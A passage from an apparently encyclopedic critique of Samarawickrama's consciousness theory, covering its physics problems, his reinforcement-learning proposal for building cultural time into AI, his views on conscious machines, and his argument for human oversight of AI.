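He considers frequencies up to about that of visible light. At 5 × 10¹⁴ cycles per second, the frequency of orange light, the equation gives a particle at rest a mass of about 3.7 × 10⁻³⁶ kilograms, roughly 1/250,000 that of an electron. One cycle would last 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, which cannot be the shortest time in which a person notices a change. People need a few thousandths of a second to notice a gap in a sound, about a trillion times longer.

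Another difficulty is with momentum. Samarawickrama assumes that a "consciousness photon" turns into a particle with the same energy and momentum. A photon of energy *E* has momentum *E*/*c*. A particle with the same energy and some rest mass has a smaller momentum, √(*E²* − *m²c⁴*)/*c*. The two are equal only if the rest mass is zero, but his theory requires it to be greater than zero.

His later papers extend the theory to gravity and quantum mechanics. He adds a new particle, the "primion", and argues that quantum events only look random because physicists leave consciousness out. Closer To Truth's *Samarawickrama’s Fundamental, Frequency-Bearing Field*, a summary that he checked in May 2025, describes the primion as the basis of hidden variables, unseen quantities that determine the outcomes of these events. According to the theory, physical instruments cannot detect these variables,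 so the theory does not conflict with existing measurements, but no measurement could support it either.

He also changed the theory's foundations in his later work. In the 2022 conference paper, he accepted physicalism, the view that everything that exists is physical. In *The Mind, Experience, Observation, and Reality* (2025), he starts from Theravada Buddhist philosophy, in which mind and matter are distinct realities, and recommends meditation as a way to validate his claims. He adds that language cannot communicate the experience a meditator reaches. People who repeated the meditation would therefore have no way to compare results.

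No independent researchers appear to have tested or developed his theory. Closer To Truth, a television series and website about science and philosophy, includes it in a large catalogue of theories of consciousness. Another entry quotes his 2023 paper and says that a large majority of quantum physicists do not take such ideas seriously.

### Time and human culture in AI

Samarawickrama applied these ideas to AI in *Unifying Consciousness and Time to Enhance Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He argues that AI will fit into human society only if its designers teach it how people experience time, including body clocks, seasons and the customs that grew up around them. His conceptual argument draws on physics, Greek mythology, astrology, Aboriginal astronomy and biology, and he reports no experiment or working system.

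The main technical proposal is to use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, receiving a reward or a penalty for each action it chooses. Samarawickrama suggests that designers build cultural values into the rewards. A program that schedules meetings, for example, might lose points for booking one on a religious holiday.

He does not write out such a reward rule, which would be the hardest part. Designers would have to decide whose holidays count and how heavily to penalise each mistake, the kind of human choices he warned about in his submission. Numbering the steps would not be enough for the program to learn about nights or seasons, because the step number is only a counter. Its observations would have to include clues to them, such as the date.

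His suggestion for biological rhythms is more practical. He cites a 2018 study that examined how people's behaviour varies using cyclic hidden Markov models, a statistical method for finding repeating cycles in data. A health app could use this method to learn a person's usual pattern of mood or sleep without any theory of consciousness.

In the same paper, Samarawickrama wrongly claims that quantum entanglement, in which measurements on two separated particles give linked results, can transfer information faster than light. Physicists have proved that, under quantum mechanics, nobody can use entanglement to send a message faster than light, and he cites that proof in his 2025 paper.

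### Conscious machines and accountability

He has become more sceptical about conscious AI. In 2023 he told UTS that awareness "can be seen in life, AI and even physical realities like entangled particles", and that research could lead to robots that are aware and able to think. By 2025 he held that computation alone can never make AI conscious. He now proposes connecting AI to a living brain or to organoids, small clusters of cells grown in a laboratory to resemble an organ.

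This is his main proposal in neurotechnology, the field that connects devices to the nervous system, and it remains theoretical. If an organoid made a machine able to feel, as he hopes, the machine might also be able to suffer, and its owner would need an ethical justification for using it as a tool.

Samarawickrama also uses the theory to argue for human oversight, the subject of a paper he gave at an IEEE conference in 2024. He holds that accountability depends on consciousness, which AI lacks, so a person must stay involved in its decisions. The law does not generally tie accountability to consciousness. Courts hold companies liable, and a legislature could in principle make an AI system liable too, for instance by requiring it to hold insurance. A stronger reason to keep people responsible is that they choose what a system is for and can change or withdraw it. He made a similar argument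 in 2022, before he published any theory of consciousness.
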